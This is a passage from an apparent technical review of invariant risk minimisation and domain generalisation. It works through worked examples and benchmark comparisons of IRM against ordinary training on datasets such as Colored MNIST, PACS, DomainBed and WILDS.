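Zhang and colleagues turned this approach into a method called BLOC-IRM, which averages the classifiers themselves into one and penalises the gradient of each environment's loss at that average. It had the highest accuracy on all five datasets in their main comparison, although it led ERM by only 0.4 points on PACS. When they widened the network's hidden layers beyond the usual 390 units on Colored MNIST, nearly all the methods lost accuracy. Bayesian IRM, sparse IRM and BLOC-IRM held up best at 800 units or more.

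Yoshida and Slavakis retested three of these methods in 2025 using ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11.7 million parameters. The table gives test accuracy averaged over three runs. Colored FashionMNIST replaces the digits with pictures of clothing, and VLCS combines photographs from four collections.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
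| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% | 48.4% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% | 68.2% |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| BLOC-IRM | 67.2% | 67.3% | 71.3% | 51.2% | 64.2% |

Bayesian IRM kept a small advantage over IRMv1 on the two coloured datasets and on PACS, but not on VLCS. BLOC-IRM lost its earlier lead and averaged four points less than IRMv1. The two studies used different training settings and test environments, so the reversal doesn't show which result is more typical. It suggests, however, that gains of a point or two depend heavily on the set-up.

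During the last 50 passes through the Colored MNIST data, IRMv1's training penalty was close to zero, but its test accuracy was lower than for versions whose penalty extrapolates beyond the training environments. One would expect this if the network had partly overfitted the penalty.

The same experiments count against the stronger view that a large network makes the penalty useless. IRMv1 scored 65.7% on Colored MNIST with a network of 0.3 million parameters and 64.7% with ResNet-18, which is almost forty times larger. This difference is within the variation between runs, and ERM with ResNet-18 reached only 30.9%. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers selected models using validation data from the test environment. Even so, IRMv1 did not collapse to the ERM solution, whereas it did in the simulations of Wald and colleagues. A plausible reason is that the network never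 finished memorising its labels, a quarter of which were randomly flipped. If a network fits every label with a margin of 5, its penalty, weighted by the λ of 10⁶ used here, is still above 1,000 in each environment. This may keep training from reaching the much larger margins at which the penalty vanishes.

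## The view that invariance discards too much

The explanations so far describe how training misses the optimal invariant predictor. A more basic objection is that this predictor may be the wrong target. A correlation can vary between environments and still improve predictions in nearly all of them. IRM is designed to discard such correlations, so accuracy falls even when the method works as intended. This loss differs from over-invariance, where a penalty removes features that are themselves invariant.

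### What ignoring colour costs

In the two-bit model with a digit error rate of 0.25 and a colour error rate β that averages 0.15 in training, the ERM predictor always has the same sign as the colour bit, so it is right with probability 1 − β. The invariant predictor is right with probability 0.75 whatever β is.

| Colour error rate β | ERM accuracy | Invariant predictor's accuracy | Best possible accuracy in that environment |
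|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 75% | 95% |
| 0.15 | 85% | 75% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 75% | 90% |

At the training average, the invariant predictor is ten percentage points less accurate than ERM. ERM stays more accurate until β, the error rate of the colour rule, passes 0.25, which is two thirds above its training average. Under the square loss, the threshold is slightly higher. The ERM predictor's loss is about 0.064 + 1.023β, which reaches the invariant predictor's 0.375 when β is about 0.30.

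Both measures are linear in β, so a user who cares about average performance needs to know only the average β in future environments. Suppose that each new environment either resembles the training data, with β = 0.15, or reverses the colours, with β = 0.9. ERM then has the higher expected accuracy if the chance of a reversal is below 13%, and the lower expected loss if it is below about 20%. A user who cares about the worst case should choose the invariant predictor if a reversal is possible. The training data contain no information about how often reversals happen, so they can't determine which predictor is better.

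### Why the invariant predictor is not the Bayes predictor

The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the *Bayes predictor*, the rule with the lowest possible error in a given environment. For the square loss, it is the average label given the whole input, $\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid X]$. The optimal invariant predictor is the average label given the invariant features alone, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{\text{inv}}]$. They coincide only if the invariant features are fully informative, so that the rest of the input adds nothing. Otherwise the invariant predictor has an extra loss of

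$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{\text{inv}}]\big)^2\Big].$$

In the two-bit model this is 0.157 at β = 0.15 and zero at β = 0.5, where colour is useless. At β = 0.9, the reversed environment, colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, so a rule that inverts it is right 90% of the time. The value there is 0.214, so the invariant predictor is far from the best rule even in that environment. But the Bayes predictor gives colour opposite signs at β = 0.1 and β = 0.9, so no fixed rule can match it in both environments.

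### Features that vary only a little

Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, make the objection for features that really do cause the label. A cause can have different effects in different places. The same word, for example, can have different connotations in different communities. In their simplest example,

$$y = x_1 + c_e\,x_2 + \text{noise},$$

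where $c_e$ is 1 in some environments and −1 in others, and all three terms have variance σ². A third input is an effect of $y$. Only $x_1$ has a stable relation to the label, so IRM uses $x_1$ alone and has an expected squared error of 2σ². A model that also uses $x_2$ has an error of σ² if it has the right sign for $c_e$ and 5σ² if it has the wrong one.

Their lemma extends this to many features. The label is a weighted sum of independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, plus noise. The first feature has weight $w_{\text{inv}}$ in every environment. The other weights, $w_i^e$, vary between environments and are all zero in one training environment. IRM with the gradient condition then keeps the first feature and drops the others.

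To see why, write $\phi_i$ for the weight that the predictor puts on feature $i$. The gradient condition is

$$\sum_i \phi_i^2 = \sum_i w_i^e\,\phi_i \quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

In the environment where the other weights are zero, the right side is just $w_{\text{inv}}\phi_1$. Subtracting that equation from the one for any other environment leaves $\sum_{i \ge 2} w_i^e \phi_i = 0$. For a predictor that meets the condition, the loss therefore reduces to a constant minus $w_{\text{inv}}\phi_1$, and the varying features cannot lower it. Training makes $w_{\text{inv}}\phi_1$ as large as the condition allows, which means $\phi_1 = w_{\text{inv}}$ and zero for every other weight. (The published proof sets $\phi_1 = w_{\text{inv}}$ at the start. The subtraction makes that step unnecessary.)

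This argument applies however small the variation is. Suppose there are two features. The first always has a weight of 1, and the second has a weight of 0.9 in one environment and 1.1 in the other. The two gradient conditions differ by $0.2\,\phi_2$, so $\phi_2$ must be zero. Dropping the second feature adds 0.81 to the squared error in one environment and 1.21 in the other. Keeping it with a weight of 1 would add only 0.01 in each, and would also give a lower error than dropping it in any new environment where its true weight is above 0.5.

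IRMv1 is less strict than this because its penalty is finite. In the two-feature example, the predictor without the second feature has the lower objective only when λ exceeds 25. A smaller λ would keep a useful cause, but it would also keep a shortcut that varies this little.

### Invariance within a group of environments

Choraria and colleagues propose *partial invariance*, which applies IRM's condition only to a group of training environments that resemble the one where the model will be used. In the example with $c_e$, $x_2$ is an invariant feature within a group where $c_e$ is always 1. IRM can then use both causes and still reject the third input, whose relation to the label changes with σ². One version of the method trains only on the chosen group. The other computes the training loss on all environments and applies the penalty only within the group, which wastes less data.

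Choosing the group is difficult because, without outside information, the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of environments. The main theorem therefore assumes an oracle that reveals whether an environment differs from a reference environment in at most a given number of feature weights. The theorem bounds the probability that every environment in the group shares the weight of one feature of interest. With 20 features, a limit of two differences and at least twice as many possible weights for the other varying features, the bound is 17/18 per environment, or about 75% for a group of five. A larger group provides more evidence against shortcuts but is more likely to include an environment with a different weight for the feature of interest.

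Dates can replace the oracle when relations drift over time. In one experiment, a linear model trained on data from older houses predicted the prices of houses built between 1970 and 2010, with each decade as an environment.

| Method | Older houses used | Average squared error | Error in the worst decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| ERM | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
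| Partial invariance, group only | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |
| Partial invariance, all data in the loss | 1910–1970, penalty on 1930–1970 | 0.490 | 1.035 |

IRM did worse than ERM even in the worst decade, where it should have an advantage. Partial invariance corrected this, but most of its gain in average error came from leaving out the oldest houses, since ERM improved almost as much when those houses were left out. The invariance condition itself seems to have helped mainly in the worst decade.

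The other experiments also favour partial invariance, but their results are noisier. In one, models learned to label terms in older computer-science papers and were tested on papers from 2010 to 2016. Accuracy was 80.0% for ERM, 79.5% for IRM and 81.2% for the best version of partial invariance. On photographs of cats and dogs in different settings, partial invariance averaged 73.5%, compared with 68.7% for ERM on a similar selection of data and 62.4% for ERM on the full set. Each photograph figure is the average of three runs, which often differed by more than ten percentage points.

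Choraria and colleagues concede that ERM would probably beat both IRM and partial invariance in the simplified setting of their theory. All the features there are causes, so the model has no shortcuts to avoid. Their argument for invariance applies to data where a model has to separate causes from effects and confounded variables. In such data, using a group of similar environments has the drawback described earlier, because the shortcuts also vary less within the group.

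### Causal features on sixteen real tasks

If correlations that vary between environments are often worth using, a model restricted to the causes of the label should lose accuracy on real data, even in new environments. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset has natural groups, such as people of different races in a diabetes survey. The researchers trained models on some groups and tested them on others.

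For each task, they used published research to sort the features. *Causal* features almost certainly influence the label, and the label is unlikely to influence them. *Arguably causal* features include these, along with features that plausibly influence the label or whose influence runs both ways. For diabetes, education and former smoking are causal and obesity is arguably causal, while high blood pressure is anti-causal, meaning it is an effect of the disease. They then compared the best models for each set of features on accuracy in familiar groups, accuracy in new groups, and the drop between the two.

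Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new groups on all 16 tasks, up to error bars. The arguably causal set came second and the causal set last. Causal features did not make models more stable either. Accuracy dropped significantly less with all features than with causal features on seven tasks, and the causal set had a smaller drop only on a hospital-mortality task, where its model always predicted the majority label.

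Anti-causal features provide the most direct evidence for using unstable correlations. On the five tasks that had them, these features alone predicted about as well as a constant in familiar groups, and on two tasks they predicted extremely badly in new groups. Adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy in new groups on all five tasks.

Part of the gap between the causal and full sets reflects how cautiously Nastl and Hardt chose the causal features. On two of the hospital tasks the causal set had five features out of 7,491, and on seven of the 16 tasks a model with only causal features did little more than predict the majority label. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test and come much closer to the full set. On 15 tasks their drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from the full set's. Misclassified features are unlikely to explain the ranking, because among 500 random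 subsets per task, the only ones that clearly beat the full set were a few on a task about students' answers. Those subsets all lacked the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause.

Nastl and Hardt tested IRM, V-REx and three related methods on the eight tasks with enough training groups. None outperformed standard models trained on the arguably causal features. IRM's accuracy usually fell between that of standard models trained on the causal features and that of those trained on the arguably causal features. That would be expected if IRM had discarded useful unstable features, although Nastl and Hardt note that the methods may simply have had little predictive power.

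### Causes that nobody recorded

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) attributes these results to hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that influence both the inputs and the label. When the distribution of a hidden confounder changes between environments, the relation between the label and its recorded causes can change too. The causal features are then no longer invariant, and a non-causal feature can help predict the label because it carries information about the hidden confounder.

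A small example shows how this makes a single fixed rule fail. Let the hidden variable $u$ be constant within each of three environments, with values 0, 5 and 10. Let $X$ equal $u$ plus noise of variance 1, and let $Y = X - 2u$. Within each environment, $Y$ rises by 1 when $X$ rises by 1. In the pooled data, the fitted slope is about −0.89, because environments with a higher average $X$ have a lower average $Y$. A model that also receives the environment's average of $X$, which equals $u$, can predict $Y$ perfectly. In a similar simulation by Reddy and colleagues, ERM, IRM and V-REx all learned the reversed trend, whereas a model given summary statistics of each environment learned the correct one.

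They measure how much information a prediction carries about the label. When the hidden variable affects both the inputs and the label, and one of these causes the other, this amount equals the information that the features carry about the label *within* each environment, minus what the classifier loses. They conclude that a model should learn relations specific to each environment as well as invariant ones.

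The case against using only the causal features is stronger than the case for using every available feature. *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy and colleagues' 2026 presentation of the work, compares five methods, including IRM and V-REx, on the three sets of features. In new environments, all five did better with the full set than with the causal set, by 2.7 to 7.1 points. But only IRM and a tree-based method did better with the full set than with the arguably causal set.

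### When some labels from the target are available

A user who can label a few examples from the new environment does not have to guess how large the shift is. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for linear regression with plenty of data from the old environments (the *source*) and few labelled examples from the new one (the *target*). Causal knowledge takes the form of a list of feature sets that may be invariant. Each set gives one candidate model, trained on the source.

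Their main example has two causes of the label, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two effects, $X_3$ and $X_4$. Every noise term has variance 1. In the target, outside influences add $t$ to each of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, while $X_4$ depends on the label as before. A model that uses all four features averages three equally noisy estimates of the label: $X_1 + X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$. Its squared error in the source is $1/3$. In the target, the estimate from $X_3$ is too high by $t$, so the prediction is too high by $t/3$ and the error is $1/3 + t^2/9$.

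| Shift $t$ | All four features | Causes and $X_4$ | Causes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Dropping the unstable effect $X_3$ helps only when $t$ exceeds √(3/2), or about 1.22 times the standard deviation of the noise. A purely causal model beats the full one only when $t$ exceeds √6, about 2.45. The causal model also does worse than the model with $X_4$ at every $t$, because it leaves out $X_4$, a perfectly stable effect of the label.

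The number of labels needed to pick the best candidate depends on the *margin* Δ, the difference in target error between a candidate and the best one. About $\log M/\Delta$ labelled examples suffice, where $M$ is the number of candidates that survive a first screening, if the source sample is large enough, the inputs have not shifted too far and the best candidate is close to the best linear rule for the target. There is also a minimum sample size, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled examples may require about $1/\Delta^2$ examples.

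The procedure splits the labelled examples in half. With the first half, it trains a model on the target alone and discards candidates whose predictions are too far from that model's. If no candidates remain, it returns the target-only model, which protects the user from a misleading source. With the second half, it combines the remaining candidates into one predictor, rejects those far from the combination, and repeats until nothing changes.

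Kostin and colleagues also prove that the dependence on 1/Δ is unavoidable. With two candidates and fewer than a constant times 1/Δ labelled examples, for every algorithm there is a problem on which it has a fixed chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8, even with unlimited source data. Causal knowledge of this kind therefore cannot reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed when the margin is small. In the example, the margin between the full model and the one without $X_3$ is $|t^2/9 - 1/6|$. It vanishes near $t$ = 1.22, where the choice hardly matters, and grows roughly with the square of the shift when the shift is large.

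In their simulations, a shorter list of candidates reduced errors at intermediate shifts, where four labelled examples were too few to reject the bad candidates. Eight examples reduced the problem considerably. For small shifts, the procedure correctly fell back on the full model. For large ones, it selected the causes and $X_4$ with only four examples, even when its list contained all 16 possible feature sets and so reflected no causal knowledge.

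The researchers also ran the procedure on measurements from a physical light tunnel and on gene-expression data. No set of genes passed the invariance test, so they gave the procedure all 512 subsets. The gene experiment therefore tests the selection procedure, not causal invariance.

### The worst case as a defence

One reply to all these comparisons is that IRM is meant for the worst environment, and one new hospital or group of survey respondents is seldom the worst case. Nastl and Hardt restate the theoretical result that no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the causal one if the data include all direct causes of the label, the way they produce the label never changes, and the features may otherwise shift by any amount. They dispute only that typical tabular data meet these assumptions. In their synthetic experiments, causal features did best in new domains only after a strong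 shift.

The defence holds, but it makes the case for IRM depend on a judgement about whether a correlation will reverse. Giving up ten points of accuracy may be worthwhile to avoid relying on a shortcut like colour, whose meaning could easily reverse. The same loss is harder to justify for a symptom that accompanies a disease in every hospital, at slightly different rates, because that correlation may never reverse.

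### Relearning the unstable features at test time

Both sides of this argument assume that the model is fixed before it is used in the new environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting, first trains a predictor on the stable features, for instance with IRM's penalty, and extracts the unstable features separately. In the new environment, it uses the stable predictor to assign provisional labels (*pseudo-labels*) to unlabelled inputs. It then learns from these how the unstable features relate to the label there.

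Pseudo-labels contain errors, so the method has to correct for them. Let the label $Y$ be 0 or 1, let $\hat Y$ be a pseudo-label drawn at random with the probability that the stable predictor gives, and let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on the two classes. Then, for unstable features $X_U$,

$$\Pr[Y = 1 \mid X_U] = \frac{\Pr[\hat Y = 1 \mid X_U] + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

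The method can estimate every term on the right-hand side of the formula without true labels. In the two-bit model, with the labels renamed 0 and 1, the probability of class 1 given the digit is 0.75 or 0.25, so a pseudo-label is correct with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Suppose the colours have reversed, with β = 0.9. Among images whose colour used to indicate class 1, 40% now receive the pseudo-label 1. The formula gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.10, which is the true share of class 1 among them.

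The last step adds the log-odds from the stable and unstable features and subtracts the overall log-odds of the class. If the digit gives class 1 a probability of 0.75 and the colour gives it 0.10, the combined probability is 0.25, so the prediction is class 0. Accuracy rises from 75% to 90%, the best possible in that environment.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The stable features must have the same relation to the label in the new environment as in training, and must carry some information about the label there. The stable and unstable features must be independent given the label and the environment. The stable predictor must be *calibrated*, so that three-quarters of the cases to which it gives a 0.75 probability of class 1 belong to that class. The user also needs plenty of unlabelled data from the new environment. A weak stable predictor is enough in principle, but it makes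 the data less informative. In the example, Eastwood and colleagues' measure of efficiency relative to true labels, $\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1$, is only 0.25.

Without the independence assumption, unlabelled data may not determine how to use the unstable feature. Suppose the stable and unstable features are independent fair coin flips, 0 or 1. In one world the label is 1 only when both features are 1, and in another it is 1 only when the stable feature is 1 and the unstable one is 0. Both worlds have the same unlabelled data and the same relation between the stable feature and the label, but when the stable feature is 1, the unstable feature predicts opposite labels in the two worlds.

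The experiments included the two-bit model, with colour error rates of 0.05 and 0.30 in training and 0.90 at test, and a second synthetic dataset that violates the independence assumption. They also included PACS, with each of its four kinds of picture serving in turn as the test environment.

| Method | Two-bit data | Dependent features | Photographs | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
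| ERM | 9.9% | 11.6% | 93.0% | 79.3% | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 69.6% | 93.3% | 78.7% | 75.4% | 65.6% |
| Stable Feature Boosting, before adaptation | 74.7% | 74.9% | 93.7% | 78.1% | 73.7% | 69.7% |
| Stable Feature Boosting, after adaptation | 89.2% | 88.6% | 95.8% | 80.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% |

On the two-bit data, adaptation recovered nearly all the accuracy lost by enforcing invariance. It did almost as well with dependent features, perhaps because the dependence was weak in the test environment. However, the researchers chose the settings using a validation environment close to the test one. On PACS, adaptation added two to three points for every kind of picture. On Camelyon17, a dataset of medical images from several hospitals, all the methods performed about equally well once tuned.

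Stable Feature Boosting can recover the useful correlations that invariance discards, but only where IRM or a similar method has already found a stable predictor. If the supposedly stable predictor relies on colour, its pseudo-labels will be mostly wrong when the correlation between colour and label reverses, and adaptation will reinforce the mistake. Retraining an ERM model on its own pseudo-labels left its accuracy on the two-bit data at 9.9%.

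## The view that ordinary training does as well

IRM is worth its extra complexity only if it beats ordinary training on data that people want to classify. Large comparisons on naturally occurring data have mostly found that it does not. Nastl and Hardt found this on tabular data, and two image-heavy benchmarks had produced the same result in 2021. The reason for these results matters as much as the scores, because IRM could still have an advantage on data that a benchmark leaves out.

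### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared ERM, IRM, V-REx and eleven other methods under identical conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both worked on the 2019 IRM paper, so they had no obvious motive to bias the comparison against IRM. Their testbed, DomainBed, measures *domain generalisation*, which is how well a model trained on several environments (called domains in this field) predicts in one it has not seen.

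DomainBed contains seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are synthetic, and PACS and VLCS were described earlier. Office-Home has 65 kinds of objects in four styles, Terra Incognita has animals at four camera-trap locations, and DomainNet has 586,575 images in six styles, including sketches and clip art. The researchers held out each environment in turn and trained on the others. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method and held-out environment. They ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in all. They gave ERM the same search as the other methods, unlike in the 2019 experiment.

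They chose among the 20 trained models in three ways. *Training-domain validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments. *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains on all but one training environment, tests on the one left out, repeats this for each environment, and averages the results. *Test-domain validation* uses labelled data from the hidden environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this last method valid for benchmarking, but it gives an idea of what better selection could achieve.

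| Dataset | ERM, training-domain | IRM, training-domain | ERM, test-domain | IRM, test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5% | 52.0% | 57.8% | 67.7% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.5% | 77.6% | 76.9% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.5% | 86.7% | 84.5% |
| Office-Home | 66.5% | 64.3% | 66.4% | 63.0% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 47.6% | 53.0% | 50.5% |
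| DomainNet | 40.9% | 33.9% | 41.3% | 28.0% |
| Average | 66.6% | 65.4% | 68.7% | 66.9% |

With leave-one-domain-out validation, ERM averaged 63.2% and IRM 62.0%. IRM scored slightly lower than ERM under all three validation methods. Under training-domain validation, DomainNet accounts for 1.0 of the 1.2-point gap, and IRM's results on that dataset varied a lot between repetitions. On the other six datasets, ERM and IRM were nearly equal.

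No method had a statistically significant advantage over ERM. The paper's main claim is that none beat it by more than one point on average, although its table shows CORAL, the feature-matching method, 1.8 points ahead under leave-one-domain-out validation. Changing the network had a larger effect than changing the method. On the five datasets of natural images, ERM gained almost four points when ResNet-50 replaced the smaller ResNet-18. Some earlier studies had reported gains for their methods over weaker versions of ERM.

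The scores may also be close because of how settings are chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods behave like ERM at some settings, and IRM does so when λ is small. If those settings give the highest validation accuracy, the experiment partly compares ERM with itself.

### WILDS

WILDS, a benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), uses shifts that arise in practice, such as new hospitals, new camera locations and new groups of people. It reports ERM and IRM results on nine problems, and ERM did better in the new conditions on eight of them. On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, ERM reached 70.3% accuracy in the unseen hospital and IRM 64.2%, with large variation between runs. On a camera-trap task, ERM scored 31.0 and IRM 15.1 on a measure that weights all species equally. The exception was CivilComments, a task of recognising toxic online comments that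 scores each model by its accuracy on its worst-served group. IRM reached 66.3% on this measure and ERM 56.0%.

Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, explain why a method designed for new environments can do worse in them. They split the loss in a new environment into the loss in the training environments and the gap between that loss and the loss in the new environment. They use CORAL as their example and state that similar conclusions hold for other methods. CORAL had a smaller gap than ERM on seven of the nine WILDS problems, but its accuracy in the new environment was lower on seven of the nine. The penalty reduced the gap, but it lowered accuracy in the training environments so much that the model did worse in the new environment.

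Sener and Koltun's remedy is to minimise the penalty only among models that already minimise the training loss. This makes sense if a single model can do as well as possible in both the old and new environments, which they assume is true of their benchmarks. It would not work on Colored MNIST, where any model that minimises the training loss has to use colour. IRM was invented for problems where good performance in the training environments conflicts with good performance elsewhere, and Sener and Koltun say that their method excludes these problems.

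### Choosing λ without the test environment

The average accuracy on Colored MNIST obscures the result in the environment that matters most. The table below gives IRM's and ERM's accuracy in each hidden environment, identified by how often colour agrees with the class label there.

| Hidden environment | ERM, training-domain | IRM, training-domain | ERM, test-domain | IRM, test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
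| 90% agreement | 71.7% | 72.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| 80% agreement | 72.9% | 73.3% | 72.9% | 72.5% |
| 10% agreement (reversed) | 10.0% | 10.2% | 28.7% | 58.5% |

In the first two rows, the training data include the reversed environment, so colour agrees with the label 45% or 50% of the time in the pooled data. Colour is then nearly useless for prediction, and ERM learns the digits on its own. Only the last row tests IRM on the problem it was designed for. With training-domain validation, all fourteen methods scored between 9.8% and 10.5% in that row, about the accuracy of the colour rule. With test-domain validation, the same search produced an IRM model with 58.5% accuracy, twice that of ERM.

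The search had probably trained useful IRM models but not selected them. DomainBed draws λ between 0.1 and 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale. In the two-bit model with the original error rates, λ has to be about 1,000 to reduce the weight on colour to 0.1. If the network behaves similarly, a third of the draws are large enough. But on validation data from the training environments, a model that follows colour scores 85% and one that follows the digit scores at most 75%, so training-domain validation will always select the model that follows colour.

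Choosing the lowest penalty also fails, because the predictor that always outputs 0 has the smallest possible penalty. Choosing the lowest value of the whole objective fails too, because the objective contains λ and its values at different λ are not comparable.

Leave-one-domain-out validation has the advantage of testing each model in a new environment. With only two training environments, however, each trial model trains on just one, so IRM has nothing to compare. The method also assumes that the test environment comes from the same distribution of environments as the training ones. On Colored MNIST, when the training environments had 80% and 10% agreement, a colour-based model trained on either would get only 10% or 20% right in the other. Random guessing gets 50%, so the procedure favours settings at which the network learns almost nothing. This is probably why ERM's accuracy in the first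 two hidden environments fell from above 70% to 50%.

More varied training environments would help in choosing λ. Suppose the two-bit model has three training environments, in which colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 50% of the time. In leave-one-domain-out validation, ERM follows colour only when the third environment is left out, and it then scores 50% there, so its average over the three trials is 67%. The invariant predictor averages 75%, so validation would correctly select it. But ERM trained on all three environments would also follow the digit, because colour is wrong 27% of the time in the pooled data and the digit only 25%. In this example, the variation that makes it possible to choose λ also removes most of the need for IRM, at least for accuracy.

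The 2019 experiment avoided the problem because, as Kamath and colleagues noted, it used the test environment to choose λ. DomainBed's figures suggest how much this helps. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and that researchers should label any result that relied on test data. A user of IRM needs either some labelled data from a shifted environment or a prior belief about how much the shortcut should contribute to accuracy.

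### Features that ordinary training already learns

Another argument for ERM is that the network may have learned the right features even if it scores poorly. A network's last layer is a linear classifier applied to the features that the earlier layers compute. If ERM has learned both the shape of a cow and the grass behind it, the features may be fine and only the last layer's weights on them wrong. Retraining the entire network with an invariance penalty would then take more computation than necessary to correct those weights.

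In the two-bit model, the ERM predictor is $0.29X_1 + 0.60X_2$, so it uses the digit but gives colour about twice the weight. Refitting the two weights by least squares on data where colour matches the label half the time gives 0.5 and 0, which is the invariant predictor. The refit needs little data, since with 300 such examples the standard error of each weight is 0.05.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tried this on real networks in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network with ERM, then refitted only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group, such as land birds on land and land birds on water. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose from about 75% to 93%. On a task of recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender serves as a shortcut, it rose from about 47%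 to 88%. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both, as expected when a model stops using a shortcut that usually works. The results were close to those of a method that uses group labels throughout training.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), whose earlier theorems count against IRM, argued in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* that ERM may already learn the features needed for domain generalisation. They trained networks with ERM on the training environments, then refitted the last layer on data that included labelled examples from the test environment. The result did about as well as training the whole network with the test environment included. Refitting the last layer of a network that had only been pretrained did worse, so the useful features came partly from ERM on the training environments and not just from having many features.

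A user without test labels can't cheat in this way, so they proposed a method that needs none. Domain-adjusted regression puts the features $x$ of each environment $e$ on a common scale before fitting one linear classifier to all of them:

$$\tilde x = \Sigma_e^{-1/2}\,(x - \mu_e),$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ are the mean and covariance of the features in that environment. Suppose one hospital's machine gives readings with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and another's gives a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Readings of 14 and 70 are both two standard deviations above the local mean, so the adjusted value is 2 in both hospitals and the same rule can apply. For a new environment, the method either uses an average of the training adjustments or estimates the adjustment from unlabelled inputs.

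In a model where environments differ by such changes of scale and position, the method's worst-case loss gradually approaches the best achievable loss as environments are added. Unlike IRM in their theorem, the method has no threshold number of environments below which it can fail completely. In their experiments on fine-tuned features, it did as well as earlier methods or better. An obvious weakness is that subtracting the mean removes part of the evidence if, for example, one hospital's readings are higher because more of its patients are ill.

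*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) also separates faults in the features from faults in the classifier built on them, and gives some support to fixing the classifier. In its experiments on Camelyon17, enforcing invariance made the features worse in unseen hospitals.

These experiments support the claim that ERM often *learns* the right features. They do not show that ERM alone is enough, because the last layer it trained was the problem. Last-layer retraining also needs labelled examples that break the shortcut, and uninformative environments do not contain any. The argument does not necessarily count against invariance either, since Grunenwald and colleagues got their gains by applying IRM only to a linear classifier on frozen features.

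### Stronger pretrained models

DomainBed and WILDS are now more than five years old, and their networks are small by current standards, but more recent work still treats their main lesson as valid. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says that DomainBed traced earlier gains largely to inconsistent evaluation. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* says that variants of IRM often fail to beat well-tuned ERM. This fits its own results, given earlier, in which IRMv1 was about level with ERM on natural images and far ahead only on the two coloured datasets.

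Larger models make the old benchmarks harder to interpret. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) examined them with CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of captioned images. CLIP is already highly accurate on these datasets without further training, and the environments within a benchmark are close together by a measure of how unfamiliar one looks from another. The paper suggests that CLIP's pretraining data may have included similar images, or the same ones. If so, a test environment made up of sketches, for example, would not really be new to the model.

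DomainBed had the same problem on a smaller scale, because its networks for natural images all started from ImageNet weights. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that the protocol does not address what pretrained weights may reveal about the test environment. Such pretraining helps both ERM and IRM, which limits how much their results can differ. Someone who only wants an accurate classifier therefore has good reason to use a strong pretrained model and ordinary training. But if pretraining gave both models information about the test environment, a tie between them is weak evidence about invariance penalties.

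### Benchmarks that do not punish the shortcut

The main reply to the benchmark results is that most of the datasets never reverse a shortcut. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves wrote in the 2020 version of their paper that, in six of the seven datasets, changing the environment changes which images appear but probably not how an image relates to its label. Only Colored MNIST changes that relation. The other six therefore resemble the fully informative problems of Ahuja and colleagues, in which IRM has little theoretical advantage.

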